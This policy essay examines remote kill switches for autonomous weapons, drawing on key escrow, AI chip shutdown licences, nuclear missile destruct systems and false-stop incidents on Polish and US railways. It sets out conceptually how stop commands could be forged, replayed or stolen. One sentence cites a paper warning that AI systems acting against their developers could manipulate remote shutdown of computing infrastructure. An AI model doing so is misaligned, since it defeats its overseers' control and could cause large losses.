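Computer scientists have argued about this kind of risk since the 1990s, when the US government wanted a way to read encrypted messages. It proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device containing a government master key. Other proposals, known as key escrow, would have required trusted companies to keep copies of users' keys and hand them over in response to a warrant. A group of experts criticized these plans in a 1997 report, and the government stopped pushing for escrow in 2000. Many of the same experts wrote *Keys under doormats* after James Comey, then FBI director, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, revived the demand for access.

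Their argument has the same structure as the one about weapons. The system must open for someone with the right key, so anyone who has that key can open it, and one key or keyholder covers many users, which attracts attackers. They also argue that access makes a system more complex, and that each new feature can interact with others to create unintended flaws. In one actual case they could cite, Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the United States was watching.

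The comparison with weapons is imperfect. Police would use their access secretly and often, across products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and the secrecy makes testing harder. An army could test a stop command openly in exercises, on weapons it owns, and might need it only once in a decade. A force-wide switch is therefore a simpler engineering problem than the one in *Keys under doormats*. An industry-wide switch, with many manufacturers and foreign buyers, is closer to that problem. The theft of messages also can't be undone, whereas an army can restart drones that have merely landed, if the enemy gives it time.

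The encryption debate also suggests that an agency that wants a special power may overestimate how much it needs it. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years encryption could leave at most 40% of wiretaps intelligible, and in the worst case make all of them useless. Abelson and colleagues report that this didn't happen, and that police surveillance became more effective. An army could likewise overestimate how often it will need to stop all its weapons, and therefore how much it would benefit from a kill switch.

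### Kill switches in AI chips

A more recent version of the dispute is about the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses chips that hold a digital licence which a regulator renews periodically. A chip would slow down or stop if its licence expired, much like Zittrain's expiring permission for tanks. One purpose would be to enforce export controls after a chip had left the country.

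The paper warns that malicious people, or even AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, could manipulate a remote shutdown to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and possibly endangering lives. It concludes that such mechanisms may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a narrow set of cases. This is the cost-benefit condition in words. The agreement between the debates is weaker evidence than it may look, because the same argument has to some extent spread from one field to the next. The paper cites Anderson and Fuloria's work on meters for the security risk, and Ross Anderson also co-wrote *Keys under doormats*.

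The 2024 paper also discusses requiring several parties to approve a large training run, and compares this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. For a kill switch, the effect of such a rule depends on what the parties approve. If all of them must sign a stop command, a corrupt official can't trigger a false stop alone, but any official's absence can prevent a necessary one. If all of them must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down the whole force by refusing. The paper describes a similar risk for training runs, where a veto would give each party enormous power.

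Engineers have not yet built a chip switch that could resist a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of controlling AI chips and reports that hardware off switches need further research and have no working prototype. One design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, and each block needs a valid licence to keep its part of the chip working. Another relies on a single guard processor, which is easier to seal against tampering but is a single point of failure. Using many blocks protects against missed stops, because a smuggler would struggle to keep an unlicensed chip running. It does little against false stops, because an enemy who can block the licences makes every block shut down as designed. Redundancy inside each weapon would have the same limitation.

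A full shutdown may also be more than the danger requires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system, and proposes slowing the chip by degrees instead. For a weapon, the closest equivalent is an order that bars it from choosing new targets but leaves it flying. A false order would then do less damage, though in a major battle a drone that can't attack may be little more useful than one on the ground.

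The chip manufacturer Nvidia rejects kill switches altogether. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the chips have a kill switch and calls such switches "single points of failure". MLex covered the post on 6 August (*Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia had an obvious interest in this position because it wanted to sell chips in China, but the security argument does not depend on its motives.

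The post also rejects Zittrain's comparison with phones. Remote wiping is an optional feature that the phone's user controls, whereas a chip switch would be permanent and controlled by someone else, as if a car dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake. A force-wide switch is closer to the phone, because the army that owns the weapons holds it, while a switch that a supplying government kept after an export sale would be closer to the car. But an enemy could steal the key in either case, so Nvidia's distinction addresses trust between buyer and seller without removing the security risk.

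American lawmakers have moved away from requiring a kill switch. Their Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objected in *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the original Senate version told officials to study ways of modifying how illicitly acquired chips work. It feared this would lead to a kill switch that attackers could use to disable American chips everywhere, including in hospitals and critical infrastructure.

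A House version of June 2026, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), addresses that fear. It asks for a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and requires officials to examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. It also says nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause, which limits what the law tells the government to require but still lets a manufacturer add a switch voluntarily.

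Citing people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the final annual defence bill in December 2026. Both chambers still had to pass the bill. Eastland writes that the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Officials could then find out that a chip had gone missing, but the act would not require a way to turn it off.

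## Why do nuclear missiles have no destruct command after launch?

Engineers have known for decades how to destroy a missile in flight by radio. On United States test ranges, an officer on the ground can set off explosives attached to a test missile if it veers off course. Nuclear-armed missiles on alert have no such device. Once one has left its silo or submarine, even the president who ordered the launch cannot call it back.

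The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, refused to add a destruct command to its missiles. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, SAC feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all of them in midflight. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, quote Schlosser's account but argue that the United States should now add the device. The security argument against a universal kill switch rests on the same fear that an enemy could trigger it. A false destruct command during a nuclear war could have left the United States without its land-based missiles, and an enemy who expected to send one might have been more willing to attack first.

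Allen and Levin also quote General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, who objected that the mechanism "would create a fail-disable potential for knowledge agents to 'dud'" the weapon, meaning that people with inside knowledge could make it useless. Allen and Levin say he was talking about "a recall or self-destruct mechanism", but the words they quote would fit just as well as an objection to locks that keep a missile from launching, and Power may have meant those. If so, the quotation is weaker evidence about destruct commands than it appears, though Schlosser reports SAC's refusal separately.

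Strategic Air Command accepted a recall for its bombers. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a Cold War report, explains that bombers heading for the Soviet Union had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to proceed. Even after that point, commanders could recall them until they dropped their bombs. The turn-back rule resembles a permission that expires, and jamming the order to proceed would have sent the bombers home. But bombers flew for hours with crews who could query a suspicious message, while a missile reaches Russia in about half an hour with nobody on board.

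Commanders could also stop missiles that had not yet left the ground. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes two ways in *Mad Fiction* (2014), his review of Schlosser's book. All the nuclear forces held codes for a war termination order, which would have set a time for launches to cease. And if only one of the five crews in a squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles voted to launch, the missiles would wait at least half an hour, during which any other surviving crew could veto the launch. SAC was therefore willing to build in ways of stopping a launch, and refused only the one that would have worked on a missile in flight.

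### Why test missiles are different

The balance favours a destruct command on a test range because failing to stop a rocket may drop it on a town, while stopping one by mistake loses only a missile and some data. An enemy also gains little from spoiling a test. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, notes that one range officer destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters after the shuttle exploded, and that another came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on its third test.

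Early versions of these flight termination systems responded to a set combination of audio tones. This method was simple and reliable, but the receiver could not verify who sent the tones. Later systems used coded and then encrypted commands, which made it much harder for a stray or hostile transmitter to set off the explosives.

Encryption did not remove the delay caused by human decision-making. An officer has to notice the problem on a screen, decide, and send a signal, and the range needs expensive equipment to track the missile throughout its flight. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes the Navy's interest in a system that does all this on board. The missile compares its position with a preset flight path and destroys itself if it crosses the boundary. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket already carries such a system. According to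 an Air Force estimate, a human decision takes three and a half seconds longer, and in that time a rocket might correct its course and save the mission.

An Air Force general told reporters in 2017 that a person might make a mistake but "Software's not going to". That is too generous. The Navy's own list of ten unsolved problems includes what happens when someone jams or spoofs the satellite navigation signals by which a missile may find its position. An onboard system has no destruct key for an enemy to steal, but it can still be wrong about where it is. (Shuttle astronauts preferred to appeal to a person. Before launch they visited the range safety officers and showed them pictures of their children.)

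Onboard termination would not have solved SAC's problem, because a missile launched by a rogue officer may follow its planned path perfectly. Only someone who knows that the launch was unauthorised can tell that anything is wrong.

### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, says that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the always/never rule. A destruct command would support "never" by giving the president a last chance to stop a missile launched by mistake, but it would put "always" at risk because an enemy might use it to stop an intended strike.

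The Pentagon requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of an accidental detonation be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In a fire or a crash, the limit is one in a million per accident. Designers meet these limits partly with switches that close only on a unique pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning is extremely unlikely to reproduce, and partly with components that fail in a fire before the switches do. These methods work well against accidents because an accident could produce the pattern only by chance. An enemy would search for a secret code deliberately, so the same low odds can't simply carry over to a code that people hold.

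The main safeguard against deliberate misuse is the permissive action link (PAL), the code lock that Zittrain cited as a precedent. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, explains that the United States first wanted these locks to keep allies from using the American weapons stored on their soil. Frankel dates the locks to the 1960s, by which time the country had some 20,000 nuclear weapons. Thirty years later, the Navy still had no PALs on the thousands of nuclear weapons aboard its ships and relied on procedures.

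A permissive action link locks the weapon, so a thief who has the code still needs access to the weapon or its controls, whereas a stolen destruct code could be used by anyone with a transmitter that can reach the missile. A lock can still cause a false stop, but the enemy has to block the right code rather than send a false one. Elliott points out that if a single level of command held all the codes, destroying it could make the entire stockpile useless. Sharing the codes with lower levels of command makes this less likely, but gives more people the chance to leak or misuse them.

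The Pentagon has also accepted a check that operates after launch. A sensor in the arming circuit keeps a warhead from arming until it detects the forces that its planned flight should produce, and a warhead that leaves the expected trajectory is meant to become inoperable. A radio message cannot trigger this check, unlike the remote stop command that SAC rejected.

### The all-zero codes

Blair claims that until 1977 the code that unlocked SAC's Minuteman missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. In an account quoted in the LessWrong post *how likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, he says he told this to Robert McNamara, who had considered the locks essential as defense secretary in the 1960s. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

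In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) responds by citing Air Force manuals. The version in force in 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels and instructs crews to keep them at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist has a step for a crew member to turn the switch on this panel, but none for dialling in a different number. In 1977 SAC installed new panels, after which crews had to enter a code that arrived with the launch order. The document for Congress pictured the new panel. According to SAC's declassified history, SAC made the change because it wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty and needed something to replace the second person's oversight.

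Blair has the better evidence on the most important point, that before 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without receiving a code from anyone. It is less certain that the zeros were the code. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, and SAC's history describes removing the enable code from the launch control centre. Perhaps the equipment stored a real code and the thumbwheels merely rested at zero. Elliott, who repeats the story, notes that eight digits do not match any of the usual categories of permissive action link. Blair adds that the switch unlocked the missile, not the warhead, so the popular claim that the zeros were the password to the bomb is wrong.

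On either reading, the locks would not have stopped a crew from launching without authorization. Elliott says SAC chose the zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch in a crisis, which would mean SAC deliberately made the installed locks ineffective.

### Frankel's destruct system

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a destruct command could be secure enough to satisfy both demands. He called his device a destructive action link, after the permissive action link. He also thought the United States had already promised something like it in a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union. Each side had agreed to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in an accident that risked nuclear war. Frankel searched archives and asked former officials, but found no official study of how to do this to a missile in flight.

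The government looked at the idea around the end of the Cold War. A federal committee on nuclear fail-safe measures, led by Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, drew on a study group called "Remote Destruct Options", according to NTI's *Summary of the Final Report* (2026). Cole's *Strategic Weapons* (2001) reported that former senator Sam Nunn revived the idea of self-destruct devices in 2001, arguing that they would be cheaper than missile defence. Allen and Levin write that the missiles still had no such devices as of 2024.

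Frankel's system would first detect the launch. Radar or sensors at the missile field would report it, and early-warning satellites would independently detect the heat of the engines. Satellites could also detect missiles rising from submarines. Cruise missiles are harder to detect because they give off little heat, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its own launch. The transmitter could delay its signal to avoid revealing the position of the ship that fired the missile.

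Someone then has to decide whether the launch was authorised. Frankel gives this decision to the president and the others who may order a launch. Under Frankel's rules, units that can't decide to launch must keep the people who fire missiles separate from the people who can destroy them, and if the president delegates the authority to launch, the authority to destroy must go with it.

Blair writes that Power believed he had the right to order a nuclear attack if he lost contact with President Kennedy, who had inherited this arrangement and neither confirmed nor revoked it. If Power had acted on that belief, he would also have been the person with the authority to destroy the missiles. A destruct command can correct a launch that everyone agrees is a mistake, but it is much less useful when commanders disagree about who is in charge.

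The order would then travel by satellite, because the Earth's curvature puts a distant missile out of reach of a ground transmitter. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, would cover most flight paths. Frankel calculates the power each would need:

**P = 100 × kTB × 4πR² ÷ (Gσ)**

Here *kTB* is the background noise in the missile's receiver, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the receiver's noise temperature (300 kelvin) and *B* is its bandwidth. Frankel wants the signal to be 100 times stronger than this noise. *R* is the distance from the satellite to the missile (42,000 kilometres), *G* is how much the satellite's dish concentrates the signal (158 times), and σ is the effective area of the missile's antenna (about eight square centimetres). He allows ten minutes to send fifty different 32-bit codes, each repeated six times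 with long gaps, which comes to 160 bits a second. The transmitter would need about 12 watts, roughly what an LED light bulb uses.

Frankel concludes that transmitter power is no obstacle to sending a destruct command. It would not stop an enemy from sending one either, so the security of the whole system depends on the code.

Timing limits a destruct command more than power does. According to Allen and Levin, an intercontinental missile flies under power for about five minutes and then coasts through space for 20 to 25 minutes. When the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot gas around it blocks radio signals until only a few seconds of flight remain. In practice, the command has to arrive while the missile is still coasting.

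When the missile receives the order, it has to do something the country under attack can see. Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest option, but radar would still show a missile on its way, and the country's leaders might fire back. Blowing up the missile in its first minutes would avoid this problem but would probably leave too little time to decide. Frankel therefore prefers to destroy the warhead high above the Earth and tell the other side where to look. He worries that a government could fake a conventional explosion and let the warhead continue, so he also considers a very small nuclear explosion, which satellites could detect by its X-rays. A cruise missile could disarm itself, turn towards an empty stretch of ocean and climb to where radar would see it.

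### A random number instead of an order

Frankel's destruct order would be a random number stored in the missile, with a copy kept at the control centre. The missile would destroy itself if it received that number. Since each number is random, an enemy who learned one would learn nothing about the others. If headquarters encrypted the sentence "destroy the weapon" and sent it over an insecure line, an enemy who intercepted it might break the encryption and use what they learned on later messages.

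The control centre would replace the numbers from time to time in case a spy had seen them, and it would need a safe way to send the new ones. Frankel uses a one-time pad, a second random number that both ends already hold. In his six-digit example the new code is 011010 and the pad is 110110. The sender compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and transmits the result, 010011. The receiver compares that with the pad in the same way and gets 011010 back. An eavesdropper who has only 010011 learns nothing, because every possible code is still equally likely. (Frankel calls this operation "exclusive or", which normally gives 1 where the digits differ. Either version works.)

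An enemy could still try to guess. A string of 32 binary digits has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. If the missile accepts 100 tries before it stops listening, the chance that one of them is right is

**100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 43 million.**

If an enemy made 100 guesses at each of 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 43,000. The limit on tries matters less because the receiver is so slow. At 160 bits a second, a missile's receiver could take in at most 3,000 codes in ten minutes, which gives an enemy one chance in 1.4 million of destroying that missile. The designer could lower the odds further by lengthening the code, since each extra bit halves them.

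These numbers do not resolve SAC's objection, however, which Allen and Levin attribute to Power. It was about agents with knowledge, and a spy who copies the code from a safe needs only one try, however long the code is.

Blair cites the case of Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander of a Titan II missile crew who gave the Soviets launch codes and attack options. The entire American nuclear force used the same ones, so his betrayal affected every type of missile, not only the Titan II. He also revealed the word that marked every order to carry out the war plan. Had the Soviets learned what it meant, Blair writes, they could have detected the order before American crews had finished authenticating it.

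### Spies, split codes and the disable code

Frankel argues that the damage a spy could do depends on where the codes are kept. A spy at a missile field would find only the codes for that field's missiles, a small fraction of the force. More codes are kept together higher in the chain of command, so a single theft there would do more damage. Launch codes have to stay close to the president, who may need them in the middle of an attack. Frankel argues that destruct codes can be kept further away, because an accidental launch will most likely happen when nobody has attacked and the telephones still work.

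He would therefore divide the codes into groups and store each group at a different protected site, so that a thief would have to rob many sites to disarm much of the force. He would also split individual codes, so that two or more centres had to combine their pieces or send them through separate transmitters for the missile to put together. To keep the loss of one site from blocking the order, a design could accept any *n* of *m* pieces, a form of threshold control. All this has to happen within the missile's flight time, and his ten minutes of transmission begin only after someone has decided to destroy the missile. Each extra site that has to respond reduces the flight time remaining.

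Frankel admits that none of this reduces the risk to zero. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel therefore proposes that the missile accept the destruct code in peacetime and in a crisis. If the president irrevocably decided to attack, headquarters could send a second code to switch off the destruct receiver. A stolen destruct code would then be useless, and nobody could switch the receiver back on by radio.

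The disable code goes a long way towards answering SAC's objection. An enemy would have to use a stolen destruct code between the launch and the arrival of the disable code, and headquarters could remove even that window by sending the disable code before launch. The disable code also creates a smaller risk, since a rogue commander who obtained it could make a launch impossible to abort. Frankel suggests keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command, even if the launch codes are held lower down.

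But Frankel weakens this answer by making an exception for launch on warning, which means firing because sensors have reported incoming missiles that have not yet landed. Headquarters would not send the disable code in that case, because the report might be false. In 1979, for example, a training tape that simulated a full Soviet attack fed false data to the main American nuclear command centres. Frankel wants to use the launched missiles' flight time, about 20 minutes, to find out whether the attack is real. The destruct receivers would have to stay on during those minutes, so a thief with the codes could still use them. According to Blair, SAC had designed its war plan to depend on launching on warning. If so, the missiles would have been exposed to stolen codes in the war that SAC expected to fight.

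Critics might also say that a recall would make leaders more willing to launch, since they could change their minds. Zittrain had a similar worry about arms exports. Frankel considers the possibility that a president would "play chicken" with missiles in the air, and replies that forty years of nuclear history make this unrealistic. This reply is weak, because no president in those forty years had missiles that could be recalled. Frankel also says that a destruct system would make launching on warning more credible. He counts this as an advantage for people who think the threat deters an attack, but the system would add to deterrence only by making a launch more likely.

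Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they worried that a destruct receiver would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. They disliked permissive action links, which are coded locks, even more, because a lock could stop a captain from firing, while a destruct command would act only after he had fired. Frankel hoped this preference might restart the debate about safeguards at sea, although he conceded that locks would be much cheaper.

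Allen and Levin think the technology has improved so much since then that the old objection no longer holds. They are probably right that a modern radio link could resist forgery. They also say the proposal assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, and they point to better protection for chips. They say much less about Frankel's main concern, the people who would hold the codes.

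### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Frankel's lesson about guessing largely applies to drones. Long codes are easy to use, and an army that limits the number of tries doesn't need to worry about someone guessing them. The greater danger is that someone copies the codes, so the army should consider who can do so and how many weapons each copy would stop.

His random codes suit a weapon that flies once. A missile destroys itself when it receives its code, so it doesn't matter if an enemy overhears it. A drone that lands on command and flies again the next day needs a new code, or an enemy can repeat the old one. Soldiers also often collect crashed drones, whereas nobody is likely to recover an intact nuclear missile after a launch and read its memory. If all the drones in a force share a code, an enemy could read it from one crashed drone and use it against the rest. Zittrain's digital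 signatures would avoid this problem.

Separate codes are also harder to manage in a larger force. Frankel's satellite, which takes ten minutes to send fifty codes, would need about 33 hours to send 10,000, one for each drone in a large force. A modern link running at a million bits a second could send them in about 20 seconds, so an army no longer has to share codes to save transmission time. But someone still has to load a different code into each drone and keep the list accurate while units lose and replace drones every day. That work makes a single shared code tempting, as it evidently was for the missile force that Cooke betrayed.

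A nuclear missile that nobody can stop may kill hundreds of thousands of people, while a small drone may kill a few. A false stop also does less harm with drones, since losing a drone force for an afternoon may lose a battle but would not invite a nuclear attack. Because both harms are smaller, the missile case can't settle which matters more for drones. It does show that the people responsible for a force may give much more weight to the false stop. An army will learn far more about how its drones malfunction than anyone has learned from nuclear launches.

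Submarine crews can judge whether an order makes sense given the day's news, which missiles and drones cannot do. In the 1990s, Blair writes, investigators found that hackers could take over the main radio station that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. A drone can check the code on a shutdown command, and designers could make it wait for confirmation, but if it is attacking the wrong convoy, it will continue the attack while it waits.

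The disable code is the hardest part of Frankel's scheme to apply to drones. The scheme could switch off the destruct receivers when war began because a nuclear war might be over within hours, and no launch would need to be recalled once the president had made an irrevocable decision. Wars with drones last for years. Malfunctions are likely to be most frequent while the drones are fighting, and an army may need to stop them all at a ceasefire. It could not do so if it had permanently disabled the switches at the start of the war.

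## How could an enemy steal or forge the stop command?

Suppose a general decides to stop every drone in a force. An officer at a control centre types the order, a guarded machine signs it with the secret key it stores, and a satellite relays it. A receiver in each drone checks the signature and passes the order to the flight software. An enemy who wants to cause a false stop can attack any point on that route. They can also start at the factory, or with a drone that has crashed on their side of the front.

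The digital signatures that Zittrain proposed protect only part of this route:

| Weak point | What an enemy could do | Would a sound signature prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising official | Bribe, threaten or deceive the person who may order a stop | No, because the order would be genuine |
| Control centre | Take over a computer that prepares orders | No, because the key store would sign the false order |
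| Key store | Copy the key | No |
| Relay | Send a forged order, or repeat an old one | Yes, if each order also carries a number and an expiry time |
| Receiver | Exploit a flaw in the software that handles orders | No |
| Supply chain | Hide a second switch in a chip or program before delivery | No |
| Captured weapon | Read out its secrets and study its software | Partly, because the weapon need not contain the signing key |

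### Forging, replaying and misusing a key

An enemy forges a stop command by writing a new one and getting the weapon to accept it without having the key. Secure digital signatures make this impractical, so forgery mainly threatens systems that check commands badly or not at all.

Replaying a genuine stop order is easier than forging one. The enemy records the order and transmits it again later, and the signature is still valid because the message hasn't changed. Designers usually number the orders, so that a drone that has obeyed order 57 ignores anything numbered 57 or lower. But a drone that was in a warehouse when order 57 went out for Monday's ceasefire never received it. If the enemy repeats the order on Thursday, when that drone is on patrol, the drone treats it as new and lands. An expiry time in the order prevents this, provided the drone's clock is right.

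Misusing a genuine key is the hardest of these attacks to stop. The enemy copies the key, or gets a person or machine with access to it to sign a false order. The resulting message is valid, so better cryptography would not stop it.

### The official, the control centre and the key store

An insider already has the access that an outsider would have to break in to get. An officer with authority over the switch might sell that access, act out of a grievance, or give in to threats against their family. An engineer or a clerk could do as much damage by leaking the key or approving bad software. Even if disloyalty is rare, the risk adds up across people and years. If twenty officers can each order a stop, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing that power in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse is about 2% a year and 18% over a decade.

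An enemy could also provoke a loyal official into wrongly giving the stop command. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Vignard imagines an enemy making an autonomous weapon attack civilians or its own side. The owner might then ground the whole class of weapons while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack. This would not be a false stop, since the rightful authority would have ordered it, but the enemy would have grounded a force by compromising a single weapon. A universal switch would make that reaction quicker and more tempting.

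An intruder in the control centre can forge a stop command without copying the key. Many organisations keep keys in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key, but this doesn't help if the intruder controls the computer that sends the signing request. Disconnecting the centre from the internet makes an intrusion harder, but staff still have to bring in maps, software and updates. Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, spread on infected removable drives (Alam 2022, *Cybersecurity*).

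If an enemy copies the key, the owner may not notice, because the original stays in place. Governments have lost similar digital secrets. Vignard mentions EternalBlue, an attack tool that a government agency had developed and stored. The Shadow Brokers stole it and published it online, and in 2017 it became part of the WannaCry ransomware. A signing key is far smaller than an attack tool, and a thief who wanted to use it in a war would have no reason to publish it.

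### Two railways with unprotected radio links

The best-documented misuse of a remote stop command happened on Poland's railways. Radio-Stop is an analogue system that lets staff halt nearby trains in an emergency. When a train's receiver picks up the signal, it triggers the brakes without checking who sent it.

In late August 2023, false signals stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, Poland, and traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, according to the transport news site CFTS, which cites a Polish press report. Officials said nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions by 13:00, Radio Kraków reported.

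The head of the company that runs the rail network said such misuse was fairly common, although foreign news coverage made it look like a new kind of attack. Figures from NIK, the state audit office, support him. Its 2024 audit of crisis management on the railways, *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei*, counted between 440 and 488 signals a year from unauthorised or unknown senders in 2020 to 2022, and 561 in the first nine months of 2023. The 1,971 signals caused 4,334 minutes of delay, an average of just over two minutes each.

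The delays were short partly because each signal reaches only the trains within radio range. An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* adds that the signal can't change a train's route or derail it. The network's head said these incidents never affect safety. But in a later case, *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), says a 57-year-old man risked causing a large-scale disaster by stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. Several agencies worked together to find him and caught him in the act on 3 April 2025. The signal travels by radio directly to the locomotive, so the security centres that monitor computer networks cannot detect it.

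The network operator could not simply turn off Radio-Stop, because the system had prevented many dangerous incidents. Every train company also had to replace its radios, at a total cost of about 200 million złoty. The operator had planned to do this gradually, but in August 2023 it promised to speed up. By January 2025 it had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a signal harder to imitate, according to a letter to parliament from the infrastructure ministry, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025). But the operator planned to start studying that signal only in 2025, and the train companies would have to accept it.

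The ministry expected to retire the analogue system only once a digital radio network was running. It could not say when that would be because the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule. The main project covers about 13,800 kilometres of line. In February 2026, two and a half years after the weekend of false signals, Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced that the digital network would soon cover about 1,500 kilometres.

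An army whose units and allies shared one stop signal would face a similar problem. Unless everyone changed equipment on the same day, some weapons would have to keep accepting the old signal, and an enemy could keep using it.

American freight trains have a related weakness. A device on the last wagon can receive radio commands to apply the rear brakes, according to SecurityWeek. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says the radio link relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message to detect errors. A simple checksum for the message 4-7-1 would be the sum of its digits, 12. A receiver that got 4-7-3 and 12 would know that something had been garbled. But a checksum doesn't protect against forgery, because an attacker can write a false message and calculate the right checksum for it.

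The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol, and three manufacturers have confirmed it in ten of their devices. According to CISA, an attacker could bring a train to a sudden halt or cause its brakes to fail, so the flaw could produce a false stop or a missed one. The attacker would have to be near the train. Siemens, one of the three manufacturers, says no software fix is currently planned because the problem lies in the shared protocol rather than its own product. The railway industry's association is working on new equipment instead.

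As of its September 2025 update, CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the American flaw. Poland's weakness led to hundreds of false stops a year, so an owner can infer little about how often people will attack a link from its weakness alone.

### The receiver

A drone can check signatures perfectly and still have a flaw in another program that reads incoming data. An attacker who exploits that flaw may be able to make the drone land, crash or ignore its owner without sending a valid stop order. Vignard reports that the Pentagon's testing office reviewed American weapons in 2014 and found significant vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems it had tested. That finding is old and concerns weapons in general, not kill switches. But Vignard found that industry experts gave "a clear no" when asked whether anyone could make autonomous machines foolproof against hacking.

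Security researchers in Britain worried about the remote off switches in electricity meters, and an experiment with smart meters shows how an attack on such devices can spread. Alam describes an experimental worm (a program that copies itself from one device to the next) that the security company IOActive built for smart meters. The worm exploited flaws in the meters' software and could take over large numbers of them.

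An army could buy weapons from several suppliers so that they did not all share one flaw. But Vignard points out that these weapons would be harder to operate together and might interact in ways nobody had tested. A universal switch also gives the army a reason to use common code, because every weapon has to recognize the same stop command.

Autonomy also makes it harder to notice that a weapon has been compromised. A tank's crew may realise that its controls are behaving oddly, but an autonomous drone has nobody on board, and if it is out of contact, its operators may not know that anything has changed. Even when they can see odd behaviour, it is weak evidence of an attack, because software that learns sometimes solves problems in ways its designers didn't expect. Vignard argues that operators who get used to such surprises lose one way of recognising an attack.

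When a weapon stays out for months, an enemy also has months to find a flaw in it. Vignard cites an earlier estimate that software flaws went an average of ten months before someone discovered and fixed them. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used software, lasted nearly two and a half years. If an army discovers a flaw in a weapon that is already deployed and rarely in contact, the army may be unable to repair, recall or even shut down the weapon. A stop command would be very useful then, but the army could not rely on it if the flaw was in the receiver.

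An enemy may be able to make a weapon stop without sending a radio message, by fooling its image-recognition software. Researchers have found that small changes to an image, which a person might not notice, can make software misidentify what it shows. Such errors could make a weapon call off an attack as well as attack the wrong thing. If designers program a drone to abort whenever it detects a civilian or a red cross, an enemy could try to alter its vehicles so that the drone's software mistakes them for one or the other. This would probably protect a few vehicles rather than stop a whole force, unless every drone had the same weakness and the enemy could copy the trick cheaply.

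### The supply chain

A weapon is designed to accept software from its supplier. In March 2022 an update installed by a supplier caused the computers in Poland's local rail control centres to encode dates wrongly. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, an account of the audit by NIK, Poland's state audit office, says that 19 centres stopped working. The failure led to 457 train cancellations and, by NIK's count, 128,579 minutes of delays.

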